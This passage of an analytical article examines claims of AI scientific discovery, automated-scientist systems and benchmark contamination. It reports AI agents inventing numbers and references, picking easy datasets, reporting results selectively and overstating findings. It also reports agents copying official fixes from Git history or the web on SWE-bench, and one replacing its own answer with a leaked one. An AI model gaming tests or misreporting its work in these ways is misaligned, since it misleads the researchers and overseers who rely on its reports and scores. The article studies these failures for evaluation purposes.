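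Anthropic denied it, saying that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts", that its molecular biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART. Mestre told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and could not show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

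Both sides' main claims can be true. Mestre's team may have found the pattern first, and Anthropic may have had no published account of it to read. In that case, Claude independently rediscovered unpublished work. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the Times that many people in the field know about these systems, which makes independent rediscovery more likely.

The novelty claim rests on the repeats and the partner gene, not the enzyme, so it matters which of them each date refers to. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that Mestre claims to have described the system in 2022. According to the Times, he came across the enzymes that year, and his team had known of the repeats for "more than one year". Either date would put him ahead of Anthropic, whose research group formed in the spring of 2026. A dated draft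 that describes the repeats would settle who saw them first, but it would not show how Claude came to flag them.

The match between the two findings is weak evidence of copying, because anyone who looks closely at that stretch of DNA will see the repeats. A copied mistake or a distinctive private term would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic's name for the system differs from Mestre's.

But the agents also had to choose this system from 3,500 candidates. They were looking for unusual features, and ART has some striking ones, so its place among their 20 finalists is less suspicious than it would be under random selection, which would include ART only about 0.6% of the time. The case for a leak depends on how often a Claude model with no possible exposure to Mestre's work would pick ART. Anthropic could estimate that by repeating the search several times with a model whose training ended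 before Mestre's team first discussed the repeats with Claude. If the older model also flagged ART, there would be little reason to suspect a leak. A failure would be harder to interpret, since older models are also weaker.

### Noticing a pattern and explaining it

Lucas Harrington, a biologist, made a different objection in a post that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. He argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the cluster does. An MIT Technology Review article, summarised in *Media Monitor* (2026), took up his argument and concluded that the agents had done laboratory grunt work and had not made a discovery.

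The laboratory results explain little about what ART does. Anthropic's scientists found that when a phage carrying ART infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats are copied into separate short RNA molecules. The repeats therefore probably have a function. But according to the technical report, the enzyme has not been shown to be active, and it is not known what the system does for the phage. Nobody has shown that the system edits genes. Amodei wrote that its usefulness in biotechnology, "if any", was unclear.

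CRISPR's history supports both Harrington and Anthropic. Japanese researchers reported its repeats in 1987, while studying something else. Biologists took until 2007 to show experimentally that CRISPR protects bacteria from phages, and until 2012 to turn it into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. Most of the work came after the 1987 report, but it depended on someone noticing the repeats. Many other strange repeats presumably led nowhere, and nobody yet knows whether ART will lead to anything.

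Even MIT Technology Review accepted that cutting 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring is legitimate scientific work, and notable when a general-purpose chatbot does it. Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the finding "genuinely intriguing". Such a shortlist can help a laboratory decide what to study next, even if another group already knows about one of the entries. Its value depends on how many of its 20 entries are worth pursuing, which one publicized example can't show.

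Anthropic's team posted the study to a public preprint server on 11 October. At the end of that month, the company's announcement page still described ART's function as unknown. The company's claim has narrowed since the first headlines but still stands. Claude's agents found a real pattern around a known enzyme, apparently before anyone had published it, though other biologists had quite possibly already seen it.

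### The Erdős problems

In the best-known case from mathematics, the answers had already been published. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind more than a thousand problems. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others.

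Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he did not know of a paper that solved the problem. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers he had missed. Weil deleted the post, and Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicized the results, acknowledged that the model had found existing solutions.

Each solution came with a reference, which made it unusually clear that this was retrieval. The retrieval was also useful, because older papers often state a result in different terms from the problem or prove it in passing, so a search for the problem's wording won't find them. The error was to assume that a website's label reflected everything mathematicians had published.

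Models soon began to solve some of the problems themselves. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, the company Harmonic's system for writing machine-checked proofs, solved problem 728, which asks when one product of factorials divides another. The mathematician Terence Tao described the solution as more or less autonomous. He knew of no earlier proof, although people had found similar results with similar methods. The same month, GPT-5.2 proved problem 281. A contributor to Bloom's site then noticed that the answer also follows from two theorems published decades earlier, which apparently nobody had combined for this purpose.

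In a larger study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. They settled 13. Eight of these had already been solved in the literature, and the system produced seemingly new proofs for the other five. The researchers concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than hard. They also warned of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces a proof from its training data without any sign that it has done so. A log of the model's searches can't rule this out, because the model may have learned the proof in training.

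By September 2026, AI had moved well beyond obscure problems. *Media Monitor* notes that OpenAI's agents solved a problem with a million-dollar prize. *Scientific American* asked whether they had solved the version mathematicians care about most, and a mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit. The criticism this time was not that the answer had already been published.

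## Automated-scientist systems: selected papers and independent tests

An automated-scientist system is an agent meant to do a whole research project, from choosing the question to writing the paper. The systems that proposed drug targets and solved Erdős problems worked on questions that people gave them. Most automated-scientist systems do research on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and needs no laboratory. Their developers usually cite a paper that passed peer review as evidence. To judge that evidence, a reader needs to know how many attempts came before the paper and whether the agent ran the experiments reported in it.

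### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist in 2024. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, a paper in the journal *Nature*, describe how the original version works:

1. A person supplies a template, a small working program that trains a model on a standard dataset. A language model proposes variations on it and scores each idea for interest, novelty and feasibility.
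2. The system searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, for up to ten rounds and drops ideas that look too similar to existing work.
3. It plans up to five experiments, and a coding assistant edits the template to run them. If the program crashes, the assistant sees the error message and gets up to four more tries.
4. The system fills in a blank conference paper section by section from its notes and plots, then searches for work to cite.
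5. A separate program, the Automated Reviewer, writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision to accept or reject it.

A later version needs no template because it writes its own starting code. It explores a tree of experiments, running several variants at once. At each step, it either tries to fix a variant that crashed or builds on one of the most promising variants that ran. Producing one paper takes from several hours to more than 15 hours.

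Sakana said in 2024 that its system marked the "beginning of a new era in scientific discovery". The company said the system could run the whole research cycle without human intervention after some initial preparation, produce a paper for about $15 and review papers with near-human accuracy. It also acknowledged "occasional flaws".

### The first outside test

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the original, template-based version of the AI Scientist with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. They asked it for ways to save energy in recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. They wrote the template and supplied two starting ideas, as the system requires, and it generated ten more.

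The literature check labelled all 12 ideas as novel. One was micro-batching, an established technique for training models on small portions of data. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which Beel and colleagues had supplied themselves. Semantic Scholar already listed papers on it under that exact name. Beel and colleagues think the check matches keywords without analysing what the papers contain. It had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials, but its approval was not evidence of novelty.

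Five of the 12 experiments never ran because the system could not fix its own coding errors. In the other seven, it changed little of the template. The first round of edits added 8% to the code on average, and no later round added more than about 2%. A good experiment can depend on a single changed line, but several of these experiments were also wrong. The one on e-fold cross-validation was supposed to compare four settings but used the same one throughout. In another paper, the system described its modified algorithm as more energy-efficient because training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. Four of the seven finished papers contained incorrect or invented numbers.

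Beel and colleagues' test supported Sakana's claim about price. Each of the seven papers cost $6 in OpenAI fees and took about three and a half hours of human work, most of it by an undergraduate. Beel and colleagues compared the papers to the work of an unmotivated student rushing to meet a deadline, but still found it remarkable that a program could produce a complete paper so cheaply.

Their test covered one topic, one dataset and one template, and used a model that is now more than two years old. It also predated the template-free version, which produced Sakana's best-known result.

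### One acceptance from three submissions

Lu and colleagues submitted three papers written by the template-free version to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops are side events with lower standards, and this one accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system but not which ones. They gave one of the three an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell below it. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but Lu and colleagues withdrew it, as they had arranged beforehand.

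Suppose that each of the three papers had the same 70% chance as an ordinary submission, and that the decisions were independent. The possible results would then have these probabilities:

| Papers accepted | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3³ | 2.7% |
| 1 | 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² | 18.9% |
| 2 | 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 | 44.1% |
| 3 | 0.7³ | 34.3% |

If the system's papers were as good as ordinary workshop submissions, at least one of the three would be accepted 97% of the time, so the headline result would be close to certain. One or none would still be accepted 22% of the time, so one acceptance isn't low enough to show that the papers were worse. On its own, one success in three attempts is compatible with any true acceptance rate from about 1% to 91%, using a 95% confidence interval.

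People also selected the three papers from the system's output, picking the most promising results at every stage. For the final choice, they checked whether the idea suited the workshop, whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors, and whether the formatting was right. An autonomous scientist would have to check its own code, and incorrect code was one of the main problems in Beel and colleagues' test.

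Lu and colleagues reply that the filtering only saved money, because the system would have written the same three papers anyway, along with others. This is a good defence of the claim that an AI system wrote a paper that passed review, since nobody edited the text or the code, but it does less to show that research was automated, because somebody would still have had to pick out the three good papers. The main text of the *Nature* paper does not give the number of discarded outputs, which is needed to work out how often the system writes a passable paper.

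Readers can make these calculations only because Lu and colleagues reported the filtering, the two failures and the workshop's acceptance rate, which they put in the abstract. They also said that they had submitted to no other venue and that they judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports every attempt, including the failures. Trehan and Chopra ran four research projects through a chain of six agents. Three failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth produced a paper accepted by Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI system as first author. Four attempts are too few for a reliable success rate.

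### The automated reviewer's mistakes

Lu and colleagues could not ask people to review hundreds of generated papers, so they relied on the Automated Reviewer. Its scores are the basis for their claim that The AI Scientist's papers get better as the underlying models improve. They checked it against real ICLR decisions and concluded that it performs about as well as human reviewers:

| | Bad papers accepted | Good papers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
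|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

"Good" here means only that a conference accepted the paper. Balanced accuracy is one minus the average of the two error rates:

1 − (0.52 + 0.17) / 2 ≈ 0.66

The Automated Reviewer accepts about half of the papers it should reject and rejects about a sixth of the papers it should accept. Human reviewers have the same two error rates in reverse, so the Automated Reviewer matches them on this measure.

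This matters for a system that writes papers cheaply, because most of its papers may be bad. Suppose that 10 out of 100 papers deserve acceptance. At these error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 8 good papers and 47 bad ones, while human reviewers would accept 5 good papers and 15 bad ones. Only 15% of the papers accepted by the Automated Reviewer would deserve acceptance, compared with 24% of those accepted by humans.

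The comparison is rough in any case because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, the Automated Reviewer and the human reviewers judged different sets of papers. The human figures come from a 2021 experiment in which NeurIPS, another leading conference, sent the same papers to two committees. The difference also affects the F1 scores, which were 0.67 for the Automated Reviewer and 0.49 for people, because F1 tends to rise with the share of good papers in the test. That share was 44% for the Automated Reviewer and, judging by the published figures, about 29% for the human committees. At 44%, the human error rates would give an F1 of about 0.57, which removes nearly half of the gap.

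An earlier version of the reviewer made the opposite mistake. Beel and colleagues gave it ten human-written papers, half of them accepted by conferences. It recommended only one, which human reviewers had rejected.

The improvement with newer models may still be real, since the same reviewer scored all the papers. But newer models may only be writing more convincing papers about equally weak experiments.

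### Faults that readers of a paper can't see

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for faults in the research process itself. They tested the template-free AI Scientist and a similar open system, Agent Laboratory, on a task they had invented, so it could not have been in the models' training data. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The systems had to develop programs that learn the rule.

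They tested for four faults:

- **Choosing easy tests.** The systems could pick four of 20 datasets. When The AI Scientist could see the best previous score on each, 47% of its picks came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18% when it could not. Agent Laboratory simply took the first four datasets on the list in about 80% of runs.
- **Using the test answers.** Luo and colleagues gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong label, so an honest program should score no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system used the test answers to beat that limit. However, The AI Scientist exceeded it in five of 20 runs, with a perfect score in three of them, after using only part of the data or making up a new dataset. It did not always mention this in the paper.
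- **Choosing a flattering measure.** The systems could report either or both of two equally valid scores, one of which the wrong labels had lowered more. Neither system favoured the higher score. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score came first in its instructions.
- **Selective reporting.** Both systems favoured experiments with good test results when they chose what to write up.

The last and most serious fault is choosing results by their test scores. Researchers normally set aside a test set and use it once, at the end, because the best of many test scores is partly luck. To check whether the systems followed this rule, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each project and let the system choose the best. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The AI Scientist never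 picked that experiment before the change, but picked it in 49% of trials afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%. The developers had built the selection step with access to the test scores, so neither system was hiding anything. But someone who reads only the paper would not know that its good result was chosen from several.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to detect each of the four faults in finished projects, half of which had that fault. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound projects. They inserted some faults by hand because the systems rarely or never committed them, and inserted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. They also didn't test human experts, who might get more out of the paper alone.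 Their recommendation that journals demand logs and code is still sensible, because a reader can't count discarded experiments that the paper leaves out.

### 117 papers and their files

In a larger study from May 2026, *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave three newer commercial coding agents short guidelines and let them choose their own projects in 13 areas of computer science. Each agent made three attempts in each area, producing 117 papers in total at about $9 each.

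An automatic reviewer from Stanford scored the papers on ICLR's ten-point scale without seeing any code. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

| Agent | Score, paper only | Score with code and logs | Paper contradicts files | Fake or faulty references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
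| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code's work scored about as well as human researchers' ICLR submissions, which averaged 5.42 with the same automated reviewer. But that reviewer can hardly tell good papers from bad. It scored accepted human papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores for the same papers.

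Zhang, Wang and colleagues judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a top venue, but they knew that agents had written the papers and did not submit any of them. The drop in scores is also hard to interpret. Different reviewers produced the two columns, so some of the drop may come from stricter reviewers rather than from the code. No human-written papers went through the review with code and logs, and some would probably have lost points too.

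The mismatches between papers and files are firmer evidence, because a reported number either appears in the results file or it doesn't. Their frequency also varies greatly between agents. Codex rarely invented anything, but it often ran pilot studies too small to support much of a conclusion. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments per paper as Codex, spent less time running them, and sometimes reported comparisons it had never made. A low rate of invention is therefore possible with the same simple scaffold, but it does not make the research good. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave Codex faster chips, its average review score fell slightly.

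### Two unpublished research questions

Peer review is noisy even for human work. When NeurIPS repeated its reviewing with a second committee, the results suggested about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on another try. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. In 2025 the company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language technology and a much harder venue than a workshop. But people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers, and one acceptance doesn't show how often the system succeeds.

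In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a different test, which they call a shadow evaluation. They found two research teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made them public. One paper was about controlling the personas language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables receives data unlike its training data. Each team wrote out its central question without hinting at promising approaches. An agent then worked on the question and wrote a paper, which members of the original team reviewed as they would a conference submission.

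Because the answers were unpublished, the agent could not have looked them up or learned them in training. The reviewers had also spent months on the same question, so they could spot weaknesses that other reviewers might miss.

The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing time for experiments and full web access. The original researchers gave its papers 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

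The agents did all of the engineering, except that people had to fix one bug in the scaffold. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of processor time and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Before the runs, Kirgis and colleagues had asked 12 of their collaborators for predictions. Of the 11 who predicted whether the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve, nine wrongly expected that they would.

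The agents also began with ideas much like the original researchers' but gave up on the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and, when they didn't work, concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

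Criticism did not help the agents recover. They could ask another copy of the model to review their drafts, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent and hours remaining, although their instructions encouraged them to use it all.

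Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. They reported their results more honestly than most of the agents behind the 117 papers.

The verdict warrants caution because the study covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that an agent had written the papers. The reviewers had also answered the same question themselves and may have preferred their own approach. In their essay on the study, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they are known for their position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the study's design. They recruited collaborators who disagreed with them, and they published the reviews.

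The help that the agents received makes bias a less likely explanation for the rejections. Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day when both agents had finished with papers below their own standard, and later asked them to rewrite the papers more clearly. When the researchers ran a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the questions in OpenAI's scaffold, it failed in nearly all the same ways. The automated reviews also agreed with the human ones, but this is weak support because a reviewer that rejects every draft may not recognise a good one.

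The original teams worked for months, and nobody gave other researchers the same question and six days to answer it. Some of those researchers would probably have produced a rejected paper too. The study shows that these agents fell well short of a conference paper in six days, but not how far they are from a competent researcher working to the same deadline.

### A method that the models had not seen

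*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation by the research group Epoch AI in which models try to invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper they have never seen. The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. This is a more objective test of invention than peer review because researchers can measure whether a training method improves a model, whereas reviewers may disagree about whether a paper is good.

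The score is the share of the human method's gain that the agent's method achieves:

share = (agent's result − baseline) / (human result − baseline)

If the human method raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, for example, a 15% share of that gain would mean reaching 51.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

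Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method, so their scores are not evidence of invention. They still didn't fully match the human result, which suggests that even with the right idea, making it work took skill.

The standard was also demanding, because Epoch chose a published method that worked, and most human projects don't produce one. A typical researcher with the same budget might well have scored closer to 15% than to 100%. The test also used only one method, and the models might have done better or worse with another.

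In another experiment with a similar result, Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents without internet access compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 did far better than the other models. But none of the agents produced a fundamentally new method, and the winning techniques all resembled published ones.

### Engineering and research judgement

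The difference between engineering and judgement explains much of this evidence. Engineering here means writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, while judgement means choosing a question, deciding what evidence would answer it and recognising when an approach has failed. When Beel and colleagues tested the 2024 system, nearly half of the experiments failed for engineering reasons. By summer 2026, agents could do essentially all of the engineering in two real research projects, and poor judgement had become the main obstacle.

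The division between judgement and engineering isn't perfectly clean, since an agent that tests an idea on too little data has made a poor judgement about an engineering task. Kirgis and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether their agents lacked creativity, lacked judgement or simply got stuck on early conclusions. Better scaffolds might fix some of this, for example by preventing an agent from dropping an idea until it has tested it properly. Kirgis and colleagues tried a mild version, a 48-hour minimum for exploration, but let another agent waive it.

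Newer models may also have improved. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six recent models met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees on tasks taken from its work. The tasks covered more than machine-learning research, but the result gives no reason to think the problem has been solved.

Agents with poor judgement can still speed up research a great deal if people supply the judgement. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those who used Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task had a clear numerical goal, so it mostly called for engineering.

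METR also investigated Anthropic's research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that the company's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

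These findings can look inconsistent with the rejected papers, but a formula that Kapoor and Narayanan mention, Amdahl's law, shows how both can be true. If agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If engineering takes up half of a project and agents do it 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 1.98 times as fast, even if the agents contribute no judgement. Making the agents faster still would add almost nothing, because the other half would take just as long. A laboratory can therefore nearly double its pace with agents that could not write an acceptable paper by themselves. This example doesn't show that Anthropic's speed-up comes only from engineering, and METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

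## Benchmark leakage and faulty grading

The newer models in Epoch AI's test already had information about the method they were supposed to invent. Ordinary benchmarks often have the same problem because many of their questions and answers are public, and an agent with a search engine or a command line can retrieve them. Grading programs can also mark answers incorrectly.

### Four ways to score without solving

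A system can get credit for a question it did not solve in four ways:

1. The model memorised the answer in training.
2. The agent found the answer during the test by searching the web.
3. Someone left the answer in files that the agent can read.
4. The grader accepted wrong work.

Memorised answers, or a grader that passes blank answers, can raise a model's score even without tools. But a model needs tools to search the web or open a file, so answers found there raise only the score with tools, and the increase counts as tool uplift. Grading faults that let an agent tamper with a test have the same effect, because tampering requires tools.

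Keeping the test questions secret, the usual remedy for leakage, mostly prevents models from memorising the questions themselves. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, give the example of a private genetics test built from published case reports that a model may well have read in training. A model can also appear to predict the gene behind a disease if researchers identified that gene before the model's training ended. Secrecy also gives no protection if an agent can access the answers during the run.

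### How much a leak adds

Let *s* be the system's true success rate and *c* the fraction of questions that leak. If the system gets every leaked question right, then

observed score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*s*

With *s* = 30% and *c* = 10%, the observed score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 37%. If the same model scores 25% without tools, the tools appear to add 12 points when they really add 5.

If a share *c* of a test's questions has leaked, and a system would solve a share *s* of the questions without the leak, the leak adds *c*(1 − *s*) to its score. When *c* is 10% and *s* is 30%, the leak adds 7 points rather than 10, because the system would have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. The same leak would add only one point for a system that already solves 90% of the test.

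Memorised answers, by contrast, raise both scores but reduce the measured uplift, because a tool can't improve on an answer the model has already memorised. If the model in this example had memorised 10% of the answers and found none during the test, it would score 37% with tools and 32.5% without, so the measured uplift would be 4.5 points instead of 5.

The formula assumes that leaks affect easy and hard questions equally and that the system always uses a leaked answer. Real leaks don't fit these assumptions neatly, so the best check is to close the leak and rerun the test.

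### Answers found by searching

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, tested three search agents made by Perplexity on three question sets, Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. They counted a question as leaked if the agent's sources included a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face. That happened on about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% in GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, then replaced it with the one in the leaked file. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA restrict access to their official copies, but other users had uploaded unrestricted ones, and some had removed the marker text that helps developers keep test data out of training.

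When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the leaked questions fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, it would lower the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point, because so few questions leaked. Search roughly tripled the score of Perplexity's Deep Research agent on that test, and the agent kept most of that gain when Hugging Face was blocked.

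Some of the remaining gain may come from leaks on other sites. Restricting the agents to pages published before each benchmark's release also lowered their scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, although the date filter can miss undated pages. The leak rate depends on the search engine. Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

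Medical exam questions leak far more, because revision sites and forums copy them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, ran an open agent, Tongyi Deep Research, on six medical question sets and had a language model check whether the pages the agent read gave away the answer. On MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found the answers to about a quarter of the questions. It got about 95% of those right, compared with about 85% of the others. If the leaked questions were no harder than the rest, the leak accounts for about 2.5 points of the agent's 87.3% score. The agent scored 72.5% without search, so most of the 15-point gain from search would remain without the leak.

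Wang and colleagues report that an agent's score was inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This figure is apparently the difference between its score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the questions where its search found no suspicious site (20.8%), but the two sets may differ in difficulty. The search found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two percentage points.

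A high leak rate can also have little effect on a score if the system already does well without search. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam set, but its score was 97% without search and 99% with it. The formula predicts an inflation of 0.60 × 0.03, or 1.8 points, so leakage could explain nearly all of the two-point uplift, which could not have exceeded three points.

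### Answers left in the files

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks made from real bugs in public software. The agent gets the code as it was before a bug was fixed and has to repair it, and hidden tests check the repair. The projects use Git, which stores every version of the code. The test environments should have contained only versions from before the fix, but some also contained later ones, so an agent could find the official fix and copy it.

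In 2025, agents rarely succeeded by looking up newer code. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe how CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its old test logs for cheating. Agents had succeeded this way in 0.1% of the logs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had screened for quality. CAISI found that Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later versions in the Git history, but never at the fix for its own task. In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, agents found a solution that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file. CAISI treats its percentages as lower bounds because its review may have missed cases.

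Newer models use such leaks much more. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from their environments, but *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found the same leak in the public environments of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, where it raised the scores of affected models by up to 6.9%.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports a larger effect from the Git history and the web together. Its author, Jain, works at Cursor, which sells a coding agent. An automated auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro tasks and found that the model had looked up the fix online in 57% of them and taken it from the Git history in 9%. Cursor then deleted the history, blocked the internet except for software downloads, and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and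 that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

The auditor judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes. If it could not have solved any of those tasks without the fix, its score would have dropped to about 32%, but it dropped only to 73%. The model could therefore apparently have solved about three quarters of them on its own. Counting how often an agent cheats thus greatly overstates how much cheating raises its score.

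Some of the drop may not be due to leakage, because blocking the web also removes documentation that a programmer would legitimately read. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, since it promotes its own private benchmark as an alternative. But the largest drop it reported was for its own model, which makes the result more credible.

Cursor also reran SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers more programming languages, with 18 combinations of model and effort setting. Some of the results were:

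| Model (effort setting) | Standard score | Sealed score | Standard rank | Sealed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

The same seven models stayed at the top, with fourth and fifth place swapped, but the order changed a lot further down. The gaps between models changed more than the order at the top. Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank from 14.8 points to 6.0, so more than half of the apparent progress between them disappeared.

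### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had stalled at about 81%. In February, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark because of two problems, one that raises scores and one that lowers them.

Some tests rejected correct work. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

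Models had also memorised some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark's tasks. All three could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting called `edit_only`, which the tests required but the description didn't mention.

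Leakage and faulty grading make each other worse, because a model that has memorised an arbitrary name can pass a test that a better programmer fails. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were hard for o3, but those faulty tasks make up about 82 of the full 500, or 16%. If they were all impossible, no system could score above about 84% without leaked information. Gupta and colleagues later measured 96.6% for Claude Opus 5.0, so it passed at least 65 of the 82. It may have memorised the missing details or be good at guessing what a test's writer wanted. OpenAI's reviewers may also have overestimated how hard the faulty tasks were.

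OpenAI did not estimate how many points memorisation had added to any model's score. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of memorisation and no model that could recite a complete fix. This was reasonable if memorisation was the main concern, but SWE-bench Pro's public environments turned out to contain the fixes in their Git history.

### Graders that accept wrong work

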